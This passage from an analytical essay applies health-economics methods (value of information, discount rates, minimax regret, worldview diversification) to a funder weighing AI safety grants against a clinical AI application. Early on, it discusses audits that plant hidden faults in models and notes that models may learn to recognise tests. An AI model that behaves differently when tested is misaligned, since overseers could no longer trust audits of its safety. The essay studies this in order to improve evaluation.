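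Overconfidence in the test is worse. Suppose the funder believes that the audit's sensitivity is 90% when it is really 50%. It expects to gain 29,560 QALYs from the audit. But it will switch to the application after every clean result, including those where the audit has missed a high risk, and will lose 46,440 QALYs on average compared with having no audit.

It is therefore worth paying to measure the audit's sensitivity. Finding out whether it was 50% or 90% before the funder relied on the audit would be worth 14,780 QALYs. A developer could train some models with a known hidden fault, mix them with ordinary ones and count how often auditors find the fault. The result might be too optimistic, since a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. It would also go out of date as models became better at recognising tests.

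An insensitive audit was worth nothing to the funder that already preferred safety work, but it can be useful to one that now prefers the application. Suppose this second funder gives only a 10% chance to the 20% forecast, so its average estimate of the risk is 2.1%. An audit with 50% sensitivity then has a 5% chance of raising an alarm. If it does, the funder moves the grant to safety work and gains 380,000 QALYs, so the audit is worth 19,000 QALYs in expectation. An alarm from a weak test can therefore be a good reason to spend more on safety, as long as false alarms are rare, but the absence of an alarm is a poor reason to spend less. The sceptics in the forecasting experiment typically found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their estimates, and an audit might provide such a demonstration.

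Both calculations overstate how much audits can show, because they treat the result as evidence about the whole baseline risk. Anthropic's report covered the models the company had by July 2026, whereas the forecasts run to 2100. Even a perfect audit of today's models would reveal little about their successors, especially if today's models are safe mainly because they lack the ability to do serious harm. A funder concerned with risk through 2100 should therefore assume a lower sensitivity than the auditors report for current models.

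Developers can make evidence more useful by deciding in advance what result would lead them to act. Anthropic, for example, has an early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research, but the threshold is useful only if people can tell when a model has crossed it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed this threshold.

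Outsiders can't easily judge the evidence for themselves. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. A funder might therefore gain more from access to existing evidence than from a new study. But access might not be enough, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it.

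## Do thresholds, discount rates and values of life still work at this scale?

Even with perfect evidence about AI risk, the funder would have to value the outcomes. Health economists use a threshold, a discount rate and a value of life to do this, but they developed all three for small changes, such as one more drug on the NHS or a slightly more dangerous job. It is unclear whether the same figures apply to a technology that could double people's lifespans or kill everyone.

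### When a programme is large for its budget

A fixed threshold assumes that every pound spent displaces care that does the same amount of good. That is roughly true for a small programme, but to pay for a large one, a health service has to cut its least cost-effective care first and then better care. *Evaluating big investments in healthcare* (University of Groningen, 2017) explains that "easy savings" become harder to find as the cuts continue.

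England faced this problem when new drugs for hepatitis C arrived. Assessors often judged them cost-effective despite their high prices, but so many people had the disease that the highest estimate of the bill was £772 million, about 0.7% of the NHS budget. NHS England took longer than usual to introduce them. Lomas, Claxton and Martin (2018), in *Resolving the ‘cost-effective but unaffordable’ ‘paradox’*, argued that a treatment can't be both cost-effective and unaffordable. If paying for it displaces more health than it produces, the threshold was too high for a programme of that size.

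In *Incorporating affordability concerns within cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment*, Lomas calculates how much too high the threshold is for a large expense. An earlier study of NHS spending had put the cost of one more QALY at £12,936, about half the bottom of NICE's current range. If the NHS pays the whole £772 million for the drugs in one year, that figure drops to £12,452, and the drugs have to produce 61,997 QALYs to justify their cost instead of 59,677, or 3.9% more. Paying half in the first year and the rest over the next two reduces the difference to 3.2%, which saves some health.

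A correction of 4% will rarely change a decision, but nobody knows how far the trend continues. If the excess kept rising in proportion to a programme's share of the budget, a programme that took 7% of the budget would displace 39% more health than the usual threshold implies.

Lowering the threshold for large programmes also raises an ethical objection. Patients with a common disease could go without a drug that the health service would have bought at the same price if fewer people had needed it. *The ethics of aggregation in cost-effectiveness analysis* discusses this as "numerical discrimination". Australia's drug advisory committee nevertheless recommended a lower acceptable cost per QALY for the hepatitis C drugs.

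None of this matters much to a foundation choosing between two $100 million grants. Each grant would be 0.4% of the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment, small enough for an ordinary threshold to give a reasonable estimate of its opportunity cost. The estimate would be poor for a government that spent several per cent of GDP on AI safety.

### When the technology changes the threshold

A small grant can still have consequences too large for the usual figures. If AI halved the cost of producing health care, £25,000 would buy twice as many QALYs elsewhere, and a threshold based on displaced care should fall by half. But if AI made people much richer, they would pay more for an extra year of life, and a threshold based on what people will pay should rise. Today's £25,000 could therefore be too high or too low for decisions in 2050.

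If AI greatly extended healthy life, preventing a death would save more QALYs. In the two-option model, each person loses 30 QALYs in a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that, without the catastrophe, AI would let people live for another 1,400 years in good health. The average loss becomes 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 1,400 = 167 QALYs per person, and the benefit of the safety grant rises more than fivefold. A clinical tool that prevents deaths also becomes more valuable, but one that relieves ten years of joint pain does not.

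Economists derive the value of a statistical life from tiny risks, and multiplying it by a large risk gives absurd results. At $10 million per life, a person should pay $5 million to avoid a 50% chance of death, which is more than most people will ever earn. Models of large risks therefore have to start from how much wellbeing people get from money and from years of life.

### A QALY in a hundred years

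Choosing a discount rate of 3.5% rather than 1.5% changes the value of a benefit modestly over the length of a drug treatment, but greatly over centuries.

| Years until the benefit arrives | Value of one QALY at 3.5% | Value of one QALY at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| 200 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 0.00000003 | 0.0006 |

At a discount rate of 3.5%, a million QALYs gained 500 years from now are worth about a thirtieth of one QALY today. A population of 8 billion in full health, continuing forever, is worth 229 billion QALYs at that rate, slightly less than the 240 billion that the two-option model assigns, without discounting, to the people now alive. At 1.5%, the same population is worth 533 billion.

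The Treasury's 1.5% discount rate for health includes an allowance of one percentage point for catastrophic risk, so an analyst who also models the probability of an AI catastrophe may count part of the same danger twice. Removing the whole allowance leaves a rate of 0.5%, at which the endless future is worth 1.6 trillion QALYs. If safety work succeeds, the allowance should fall, so the correct discount rate depends partly on the project being assessed.

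Some countries discount health more slowly than money. *Cost-effectiveness of hepatitis C virus screening* reports that Dutch guidelines use 4% for costs and 1.5% for QALYs. Over long periods, this can make delay look attractive. A programme that costs €20,000 per QALY today would appear to cost about €9,600 per QALY if the government postponed it for 30 years, and even less after 60. The usual justification for the lower rate is that a QALY will be worth more money in future. If so, the threshold should also rise over time, which removes much of the apparent gain from waiting.

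### People who may never be born

Health agencies count future patients, but they seldom have to decide whether having more people is good. A funder concerned with extinction has to decide this. On the longtermist view, a life matters equally whenever it takes place, and future people could be so numerous that their interests outweigh almost everything else. *Full speed ahead!*, by the mathematician Häggström, cites a well-known example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 claim that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least as much as saving 100 million lives.

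The safety grant in the two-option model lowers the risk by an average of 55 times that amount. By Bostrom's reckoning, the grant would be worth 5.5 billion lives, more than any clinical tool could save.

Others hold a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody who exists or will exist whatever we choose. On this view, extinction harms the people it kills but not the people who are never born because of it. The two-option model fits this view because it counts only 8 billion people.

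The main difficulty for person-affecting views is that large policies change who is born. If faster AI development left people in 2150 badly off, it might be worse for none of them, since different people would have existed under a slower policy. *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* concludes that we have a duty to create happy people whenever doing so makes no other difference. That would give a funder an extra reason to prevent extinction. The condition is demanding, though, because having a child usually burdens someone else.

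A funder can count future people equally and still reject Bostrom's huge numbers. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that surviving this century is worth much less if humanity will probably die out in one of the next few. Suppose the risk of extinction is r in every century. If humanity survives this one, it can expect 1 ÷ r centuries in total, including this one. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk therefore gains, on average,

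f × r × (1 ÷ r) = f centuries

Halving the risk gains half a century of human life whether the risk is 1% or 20%. The table shows how much this gain depends on what happens later.

| Risk this century | Risk in later centuries | Gain from halving this century's risk, in centuries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.5 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.5 |
| 20% | 1% | 10 |
| 20% | 20% for another 19 centuries, then 0.01% | 15 |
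| 20% | 0.01% | 1,000 |

In Rethink Priorities' models, too, the value of cutting risk now depends on how long risk stays low afterwards. So someone who thinks the present danger is high also needs a reason to expect low risk later. Richer societies might spend more on precautions, or well-behaved AI might prevent other disasters. Both are possible, but there is little evidence that risk would fall as low as 0.01% a century.

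Thorstad's argument lowers the value of the future, but the future still matters. In the two-option model, a century with 8 billion people in full health contains 800 billion QALYs. If the risk stays constant, the safety grant gains 8 million QALYs when it removes 1/100,000 of this century's risk and 800,000 when it removes a millionth, whether the baseline risk is 20% or 0.12%. Both figures exceed the application's 100,000, so safety work is the better choice in all four cases and the EVPI falls to zero. Deciding to count future people without discounting therefore affects this funder's choice more than any forecast could. With a 3.5% discount rate, most of the difference disappears again.

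### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which an economics journal published in 2024, built a model for changes too large for an ordinary threshold. AI raises consumption by a rate g each year but brings a yearly extinction risk of δ. Society should go on using it until

u(c) ÷ (u′(c) × c) = g ÷ δ

Here c is consumption per person, u(c) is the wellbeing it provides, and u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from one more dollar. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life at about $250,000 for an American who consumes $40,000 a year, so the left side is about 6 today.

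If AI raises growth to 10% a year and the yearly risk is 2%, growth divided by risk is 5. That is below the current value of life, 6 years of consumption, so society should not use the AI at all. If the yearly risk is 1%, the ratio is 10, and society should use the AI until people are rich enough for the value of life to reach 10 years of consumption.

How long society should use the AI depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. With γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and society should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a 33% chance of extinction. With γ = 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, when it is 57% richer and has taken a 4% risk of extinction.

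The difference is so large because wellbeing has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ = 2, Jones's formula gives the average American life today a score of 6 and an infinitely rich one a score of 7, so the average American should not take a large risk of death for any amount of wealth. People who consume less have more to gain. By the same formula, anyone who consumes less than about $34,000 a year would want some use of the AI even at the 2% risk that the average American should refuse.

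In a second model, Jones assumes a single risk at the moment of adoption and lets AI lengthen lives as well. Society should adopt the AI if the risk is below

δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI)

Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest acceptable risk of extinction.

| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
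|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, while halving the death rate justifies a risk of more than one in four. Longer life doesn't lose its value the way extra consumption does. For a funder choosing among AI applications, this favours tools that prevent deaths over tools that make rich people richer.

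A lower discount rate can raise or lower the acceptable risk. For infinite consumption with γ = 2, Jones finds that it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same, because the future that could be lost counts for more. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%.

That last figure is hard to take as advice. It arises partly because births continue at the same rate while deaths fall, so the population grows faster forever. Jones shows that the problem remains without this growth, since a utilitarian who doesn't discount should still accept up to a 50% chance of extinction if a fixed number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse,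 and counting it as worse would lower every figure in the table.

Jones leaves out safety research and the option of waiting for it. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* adds safety progress during a pause. A correction to the paper's code in August 2025 showed that some delay was the best policy in certain cases the original calculation had missed.

### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

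Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, sets aside the future generations of the 2013 argument and counts only people now alive. They have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would let them keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when

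(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. Bostrom compares the launch to dangerous surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal.

The 97% limit depends heavily on the assumed years of life gained and the discount rate. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. With Bostrom's lifespans, discounting at NICE's 3.5% lowers the limit to about 40%, and discounting at 1.5% lowers it to 61%.

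Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety improves. Every year of delay costs lives, since about 2.5% of people die, but it also lowers the risk of the launch. His formula for the best date implies a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r + ρ)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate now, m₁ the death rate after a successful launch, r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk, and ρ the discount rate.

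| Yearly fall in risk from safety work | Risk at which to launch, no discounting | Risk at which to launch, 3% discount rate | Wait if the risk starts at 50%, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 37% | 29 years |
| 10% | 19% | 15% | 11 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.2% | 4 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2 years |

The slower safety work goes, the higher the risk people should accept, because they would otherwise die while waiting for a small improvement. Faster safety research can make the best launch date earlier or later. With a 3% discount rate and a starting risk of 50%, raising the yearly fall in risk from 1% to 10% makes that date about 18 years earlier. With a starting risk of 20%, the same improvement changes the advice from launching at once to waiting 2.6 years. The launch is safer in both cases.

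In a more detailed version, researchers make their fastest progress just after they have a finished system to study. If such a system existed today, Bostrom's best pause would be about four months at a 5% risk, 1.3 years at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years at 80%. He therefore favours moving quickly until the system exists and pausing before its general release. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret programmes or become permanent.

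*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about timing. In its main scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the total risk, but one that begins after month 12.8 raises it, because the developer has to hold a more capable and more dangerous system while it waits. The choice between the two papers' models depends on whether safety work on a finished system reduces the danger faster than keeping the system adds to it, and neither paper has data that settles this.

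Bostrom's critics mostly object to what he counts. Häggström complains that the analysis leaves out future generations and nearly everything people want besides their own wellbeing. He also notes that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble. The point about consent is a fair criticism of the surgery comparison, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission.

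A reader commenting on a forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked humanity's survival for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom told a different critic there that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but said it may be part of a more plausible position. The paper says that its analysis doesn't support any particular policy.

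The arithmetic also ignores who gets the extra years. Bostrom notes that the risk can be read as the share of people who die. Killing 97% of humanity so that the remaining 240 million could live for 1,400 years each would then count as a gain in the simplest model, because their 336 billion years exceed the 320 billion that all people now have left between them. Adding up QALYs has this weakness in ordinary health care too, but a committee can object there before anyone acts on the total.

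Bostrom's model also connects the funder's two options. If medicine cut death rates before superintelligence arrived, fewer people would die during a pause. In the case with a finished system and a 50% risk, reducing the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 years at a discount rate of 1.5%. No single clinical tool could have an effect that large, but AI applications that save lives would reduce the number of deaths during a pause.

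## What if the probabilities cannot be trusted?

A decision model can be wrong because its inputs are wrong, as when a trial overstates how well a drug works. It can also be wrong because its structure is wrong, as when the analyst assumes that a benefit lasts for life but it fades after a year. Probabilistic sensitivity analysis deals only with the inputs, because the analyst may run the model 10,000 times with different inputs but keeps the same structural assumptions in every run.

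The two-option model assumes that a catastrophe has one fixed size and that a grant removes a fixed share of the risk. Changing the numbers doesn't test either assumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a benevolent planner would pay heavily to reduce the risk of extinction from AI even if that risk were low. Because this result holds for many parameter values, the paper concludes that the world invests far too little in AI safety. But a planner's willingness to pay shows underinvestment only if there is effective safety work to fund, which has to be established separately.

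### How health economists treat a doubtful model

*Exploring structural uncertainty in model-based economic evaluations* lists five ways to handle structural uncertainty. Analysts can run alternative scenarios, select the best model, average several models, turn a doubtful assumption into an uncertain input, or estimate how far the model is from reality.

Scenarios are the easiest option. The analyst changes an assumption, reruns the model and reports both results. This shows that the assumption matters but gives the committee no way to weigh the results against each other. A funder shown a 20% risk of AI catastrophe in one scenario and a 0.12% risk in another would still have to choose between them.

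Model averaging gives each model a weight, usually a larger one if the model fits the data better. *Accounting for uncertainty in health economic decision models by using model averaging* (Jackson, Thompson and Sharples, 2009) recommends it for choices such as which patient characteristics to include in a regression. But nobody observes the lifetime costs and health of the same patients under both treatments. Two years of trial data can test part of a model, but not its forecast for the next twenty years.

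For AI catastrophe, the data barely help to choose between models. Suppose a funder gives equal weight to a model with a 20% risk by 2100 and one with a 0.12% risk, with each risk spread evenly over the years. Ten years without a catastrophe would lower the weight on the 20% model only from 50% to about 49%. The weights would therefore have to come from judgement, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus to base that judgement on.

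In *Managing structural uncertainty in health economic decision models*, Strong, Oakley and Chilcott (2012) instead kept a single model and added "discrepancy terms", which represent the gap between what the model would predict with perfect inputs and what would really happen. Because the error of a whole model is hard to guess, they broke the model into small steps and asked whether each step would produce a correct output from correct inputs.

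Their example was a programme in which doctors prescribe exercise. The original model gave an average net benefit of £247 per person and a 77% chance that the programme was cost-effective at £20,000 per QALY. The researchers then added 48 discrepancy terms to represent structural errors, most with a standard deviation of 5% of the quantity concerned. The average stayed at £247, but that chance fell to 66%. Learning the structural errors would have reduced the uncertainty twice as much as learning the true value of every input.

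The largest errors came from the steps that predicted who would fall ill. The original model assumed that people who kept up their exercise would do so indefinitely. When the researchers had people gradually stop exercising instead, the average benefit fell to £71 and the chance of being cost-effective fell to 59%.

The discrepancy terms had shown the researchers where to look for errors, but the researchers could not have used them to predict the fall from £247 to £71, because they had assumed that errors in either direction were equally likely. They had also chosen the 5% themselves, although halving or doubling it did not change their ranking of the errors. They suggest that an analyst should at least be able to say whether a model might be wrong by hundreds, millions or billions of pounds. Even that is hard to say about estimates of a safety grant's benefit.

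Analysts may also not have thought of the event that matters. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with new drugs. A drug may damage the liver more often than expected, but doctors know what liver damage is and how to detect it. Nobody can list all the ways advanced AI might cause a disaster, so nobody can assign each one a probability.

Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate their likelihood and cost. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one official exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. Repeating the process would be useful because it would identify disasters that people had not imagined before. But the underwriters would still have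 no accident records for AI catastrophes, and nobody would know how many scenarios were missing.

### An overconfident model undervalues research

Value-of-information analysis, which shows when to collect more evidence, may not protect against bad probabilities because it uses those same probabilities to calculate the value of the evidence. The table uses the two-option model with the share removed fixed at 1/100,000.

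| Probability given to the 20% risk | Better choice on average | EVPI, in QALYs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Application | 380 |
| 1% | Application | 3,800 |
| 10% | Application | 38,000 |
| 20% | Application | 76,000 |
| 50% | Safety work | 48,560 |
| 99% | Safety work | 971 |

At the application's price of $1,000 per QALY, a funder that gives the high risk a 1% chance should pay at most $3.8 million to learn for certain whether the risk is high. It would reject a $10 million study that a funder with a 50% estimate might find cheap. If the evidence supports 50%, the overconfident funder is wrong about both the grant and the study. With perfect information, it would move its money to safety work half the time and gain 190,000 QALYs on average, fifty times the gain it would calculate from its 1% estimate.

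Exaggerated doubt causes the opposite mistake. A funder who puts the chance at 20% when the evidence supports 1% will value research at twenty times its worth and may pay for forecasts with money that could have treated patients.

Strong and Oakley (2014), in *When is a model good enough*, apply value-of-information analysis to a model's discrepancy terms, which gives a rough upper limit on the value of improving the model. The funder can do the same. Suppose the funder's model gives the high risk a 1% chance, but the funder sees a 10% chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case the two risks are equally likely. Finding out whether the model is wrong is then worth 14,144 QALYs, almost four times the 3,800 that the model gives for learning the risk itself.

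The 10% is also a judgement, so this doesn't solve the problem, but it does stop the funder from treating its model as certainly right. A simpler precaution is to calculate the EVPI using the probabilities of people who disagree, much as the Dutch rules require analysts to plot it over a range of thresholds.

### Losses without a limit

Estimates of expected loss can become infinite if there is no limit to how bad the outcome could be. The economist Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that this could happen with climate change.

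His argument starts from the fact that analysts have only a limited number of observations from which to estimate how widely outcomes vary. Even if outcomes follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, allowing for errors in that estimate gives a distribution with "fat tails", in which the probability falls much more slowly as the outcome gets worse. If analysts knew the variation exactly, extreme disasters would be so improbable that they hardly mattered.

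Weitzman then assumes that each further loss of consumption does more harm than the last, without limit as consumption approaches zero. The harm therefore grows exponentially with the size of the shock, while the probability falls only as a power of that size. The harm eventually grows faster than the probability shrinks, however much data the analysts have.

Suppose that each time a catastrophe gets ten times as bad, it becomes only five times less likely. Each tenfold step then adds twice as much expected loss as the step before, and the total grows without limit. If it became twenty times less likely instead, each step would add half as much as the step before, and the total would approach twice the expected loss from the first step.

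Weitzman calls his result the "dismal theorem". He removes the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption, based on what people would pay to avoid death. If he values survival at 100 times a year's consumption per person, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption. At 1,000 times, it is 0.1%. The expected loss is then finite, but it depends heavily on a number nobody knows. He mentions "runaway computer systems" as another possible case, though he considers climate change more worrying.

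In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) accepts that the choice of distribution matters but argues that the theorem needs unusual conditions. A later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), explains why. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it will hit Earth. Nordhaus thinks it is more realistic to treat extinction as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues likewise find that the problem depends on how a model values consumption, and they derive the conditions that avoid it.

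Nordhaus also looked at how fat the tail is. Using falls in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, he calculated that the theorem would apply only if γ, the rate at which extra consumption loses its value, were at least about 4. Economists normally use lower values. The data are reasonable evidence about wars and commodity slumps, but they can't show how likely extinction is, because they cover only countries that survived.

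For a funder, the most important objection is that the theorem doesn't include the effects of policies. Nordhaus points out that if nothing could stop the largest asteroids, they would have no bearing on what to do, however large the expected loss. Similarly, an enormous expected loss from AI is no reason to make a grant that wouldn't reduce it.

The strict form of the theorem doesn't apply to the two-option model, because the model limits the loss to 240 billion QALYs. But a funder who counts future generations has to choose another limit.

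### When a tiny chance decides everything

If including future people raises the loss to 240 trillion QALYs, the safety grant needs only a one in 2.4 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe to match the application. Nobody could tell that chance from one a hundred times smaller. A rival applicant could also claim the money with even weaker evidence by describing a larger disaster.

One response is to ignore any probability below some minimum. Weitzman objects that such cut-offs are arbitrary. They also give different answers for a programme and its parts. A funder who ignored chances below one in a million would reject the safety grant in the original two-option model, because its average chance of preventing a catastrophe is about one in 1.8 million. A programme of 100 such grants might have a one in 18,000 chance, so the same funder would consider the programme but reject each grant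 in it.

A small probability can still have good evidence behind it. Astronomers know a lot about asteroid orbits and how often large asteroids have hit Earth, so they can defend a tiny estimate for the chance of a collision. In the two-option model, the chance that one grant prevents the catastrophe is tiny, although the baseline risk is not, at least on the higher forecast. The grant's chance of success depends on questions that can be partly checked, such as whether developers would use the research. A funder should reject a grant when nobody can support the answers to those questions, even if the possible loss is vast.

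### Choosing without probabilities

Decision-makers often don't have time to find better probabilities. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting can leave society exposed to serious harm. Some decision rules therefore don't use probabilities at all.

The max-min rule is to choose the option with the best worst case, but which option that is depends on what the funder counts. If the funder counts the QALYs that each grant gains, the application is the better choice, because it yields 100,000 whatever the risk, while safety work might yield only 2,880. If the funder instead counts all the QALYs that people can expect to lose, including in a catastrophe, the worst case for both options is a 20% risk, and safety work is the better choice because it prevents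 more of the loss at that risk.

Minimax regret avoids this problem. Regret is the difference between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded in the same circumstances, and the rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the climate and the economy, describes minimax regret as less conservative than max-min.

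With the share of the risk removed still fixed at 1/100,000, the largest regret is 380,000 QALYs for the application and 97,120 for safety work, so the rule favours safety work. It would still do so if the 20% risk had only a 1% chance of being the true one, even though the application would then be expected to produce about 92,000 QALYs more. With two options and two possible risks, the rule makes the same choice as a funder who thinks both risks equally likely, so using it amounts to assuming those probabilities without having to defend them.

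The choice also depends on which possibilities the analyst includes. Minimax regret favours the application if the highest risk considered is 8%, but safety work if it is 9%. The choice can also change if the analyst adds an option that the funder would never choose, such as a third product that gains 500,000 QALYs if the risk is low but loses 100,000 if it is high.

| Option | QALYs if the risk is 20% | QALYs if the risk is 0.12% | Largest regret with two options | Largest regret with three options |
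|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 100,000 | 100,000 | 380,000 | 400,000 |
| Safety work | 480,000 | 2,880 | 97,120 | 497,120 |
| Third product | −100,000 | 500,000 | Not offered | 580,000 |

The funder rejects the third product, but adding it to the options moves the grant from safety work to the application. Minimax regret is useful for checking how badly a choice could turn out, but it is a poor rule for a funder whose options might change.

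### Plans that work under many assumptions

In robust decision making, analysts test a plan against many possible futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and revise it. They look for a plan that does acceptably well in most of those futures instead of the best plan for one forecast. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites a 2025 paper in which Mangin, Bluck and colleagues used this approach to assess British state support for nuclear programmes.

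If the funder can divide its $100 million and wants at least 40,000 QALYs whichever risk estimate is right, it can spend up to about $62 million on safety work. If it wants at least 60,000, it can spend only $41 million. The method helps by showing this trade-off, but the decision depends on the minimum the funder considers acceptable. Counting the futures in which a plan succeeds is no more neutral, because it ignores how likely each future is and how much each success is worth.

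The method is most useful when a plan can change. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that policymakers be able to act early, expand their response and adjust it quickly. A funder could pay in instalments and decide in advance what evidence would lead it to redirect the remaining money. This fails if the first clear evidence is the catastrophe itself, or if the catastrophe is one that nobody included in the tests.

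### Dividing the money among worldviews

Coefficient Giving divides its money among moral outlooks that disagree about what matters, such as relieving present suffering and protecting future generations. Its *Worldview diversification* explains that the funder gives each outlook a share according to how credible it seems, without converting everything to one scale. The funder accepts that it will not do the most good by any single standard. In 2026 it expanded its work on AI and biosecurity and committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations.

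Dividing funding among several worldviews protects a funder from putting everything into one mistaken view, and is especially sensible when each additional grant in a field achieves less than the last. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) acknowledged the objection that, with perfect information, some worldviews would probably prove much better guides than others.

In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Sempere (2023) objects that separate budgets can imply inconsistent values. Suppose the manager of the health budget chooses a clinical tool that gains 1,000 QALYs over an outbreak detector that gains 900 but also lowers the risk of an engineered pandemic. The manager of the safety budget might be willing to make up the missing 100 QALYs to get the detector. Both managers lose out if they can't trade, but if they can, the final division of the money may differ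 greatly from the funder's original split.

Dividing the money is also a poor answer to a disagreement about facts. The people who forecast 20% and 0.12% may agree about the value of a life. If the two forecasts are equally likely to be right and the share is 1/100,000, splitting the money equally yields 170,720 QALYs on average, compared with 241,440 from safety work alone. The funder therefore gives up about 71,000 QALYs on average to protect against being wrong.

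*Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* tested several rules in a simulation. Dividing money in proportion to the best guess of each cause's value came closest, on average, to the ideal allocation. In this example, that would put about $71 million into safety work. But the rule still depends on a best guess, and an allocation close to the ideal can still lose a lot of value if one cause is far better than the others.

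### As far as reasonably practicable

Safety engineers often begin with a duty to take precautions. British law requires many organisations to reduce the risks they create "so far as is reasonably practicable". Since *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 mining case, courts have interpreted this to mean that an organisation must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

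The rule is designed to favour safety. Suppose "grossly disproportionate" means ten times the usual price. If the application costs $1,000 per QALY, the organisation would have to pay up to $10,000 per QALY for safety. With a baseline risk of 20% and a grant that removes only a millionth of that risk, safety work costs about $2,100 per QALY, so the rule requires it. A donor who followed the rule would gain 48,000 QALYs from safety work instead of 100,000 from the application, a loss of 52,000.

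The difference is reasonable for a company that creates a danger and profits from it, but much harder to justify for a donor, who didn't create the danger and whose money could otherwise help patients. The rule also needs some estimate of the risk, since nobody can judge whether a cost is disproportionate without one.

Engineers record their reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises AI researchers for using the term while concentrating on tests of finished models. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers control its hazards throughout design and use, and the final tests are only part of the evidence.

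That approach is most useful where a precaution is cheap and its purpose is clear. A developer that can inexpensively protect a dangerous model from theft should do so whether the chance of catastrophe is 20% or 0.12%. The approach is much less useful to a donor with $100 million, because money spent on another precaution can't be spent on a clinic.

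## What have health systems done when the standard calculation did not fit?

The NHS has already had to value a precaution it hopes not to need. Heavier use of an antibiotic speeds up bacterial resistance to it, so hospitals keep some new antibiotics in reserve for infections that older drugs can't treat. In July 2022 the NHS in England began paying for two of them by annual subscription, after NICE estimated what each was worth to the whole population. This is probably the closest HTA has come to pricing protection against a disaster.

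### Paying for a drug that stays on the shelf

An ordinary appraisal compares a drug's costs with its benefits to the patients who take it, and the company then earns money on every pack it sells. This arrangement does not suit a reserve antibiotic, which earns the company little because doctors rightly avoid using it. Many of the people who benefit also never take the drug, such as a transplant patient whose surgeon can operate because it is available if an infection follows. According to *Lessons learnt from the UK project to test new models*, by NICE, NHS England and the health ministry (DHSC), NICE's usual methods count benefits to patients who receive the drug and sometimes to their carers.

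Most companies have stayed away from developing new antimicrobials. In 2020 only 41 were in clinical trials, compared with about 1,800 cancer drugs that act through the immune system, according to NICE's *Committee discussion* of cefiderocol. Cefiderocol is one of the two drugs bought by subscription, which means the company receives a fixed fee however much of the drug hospitals use.

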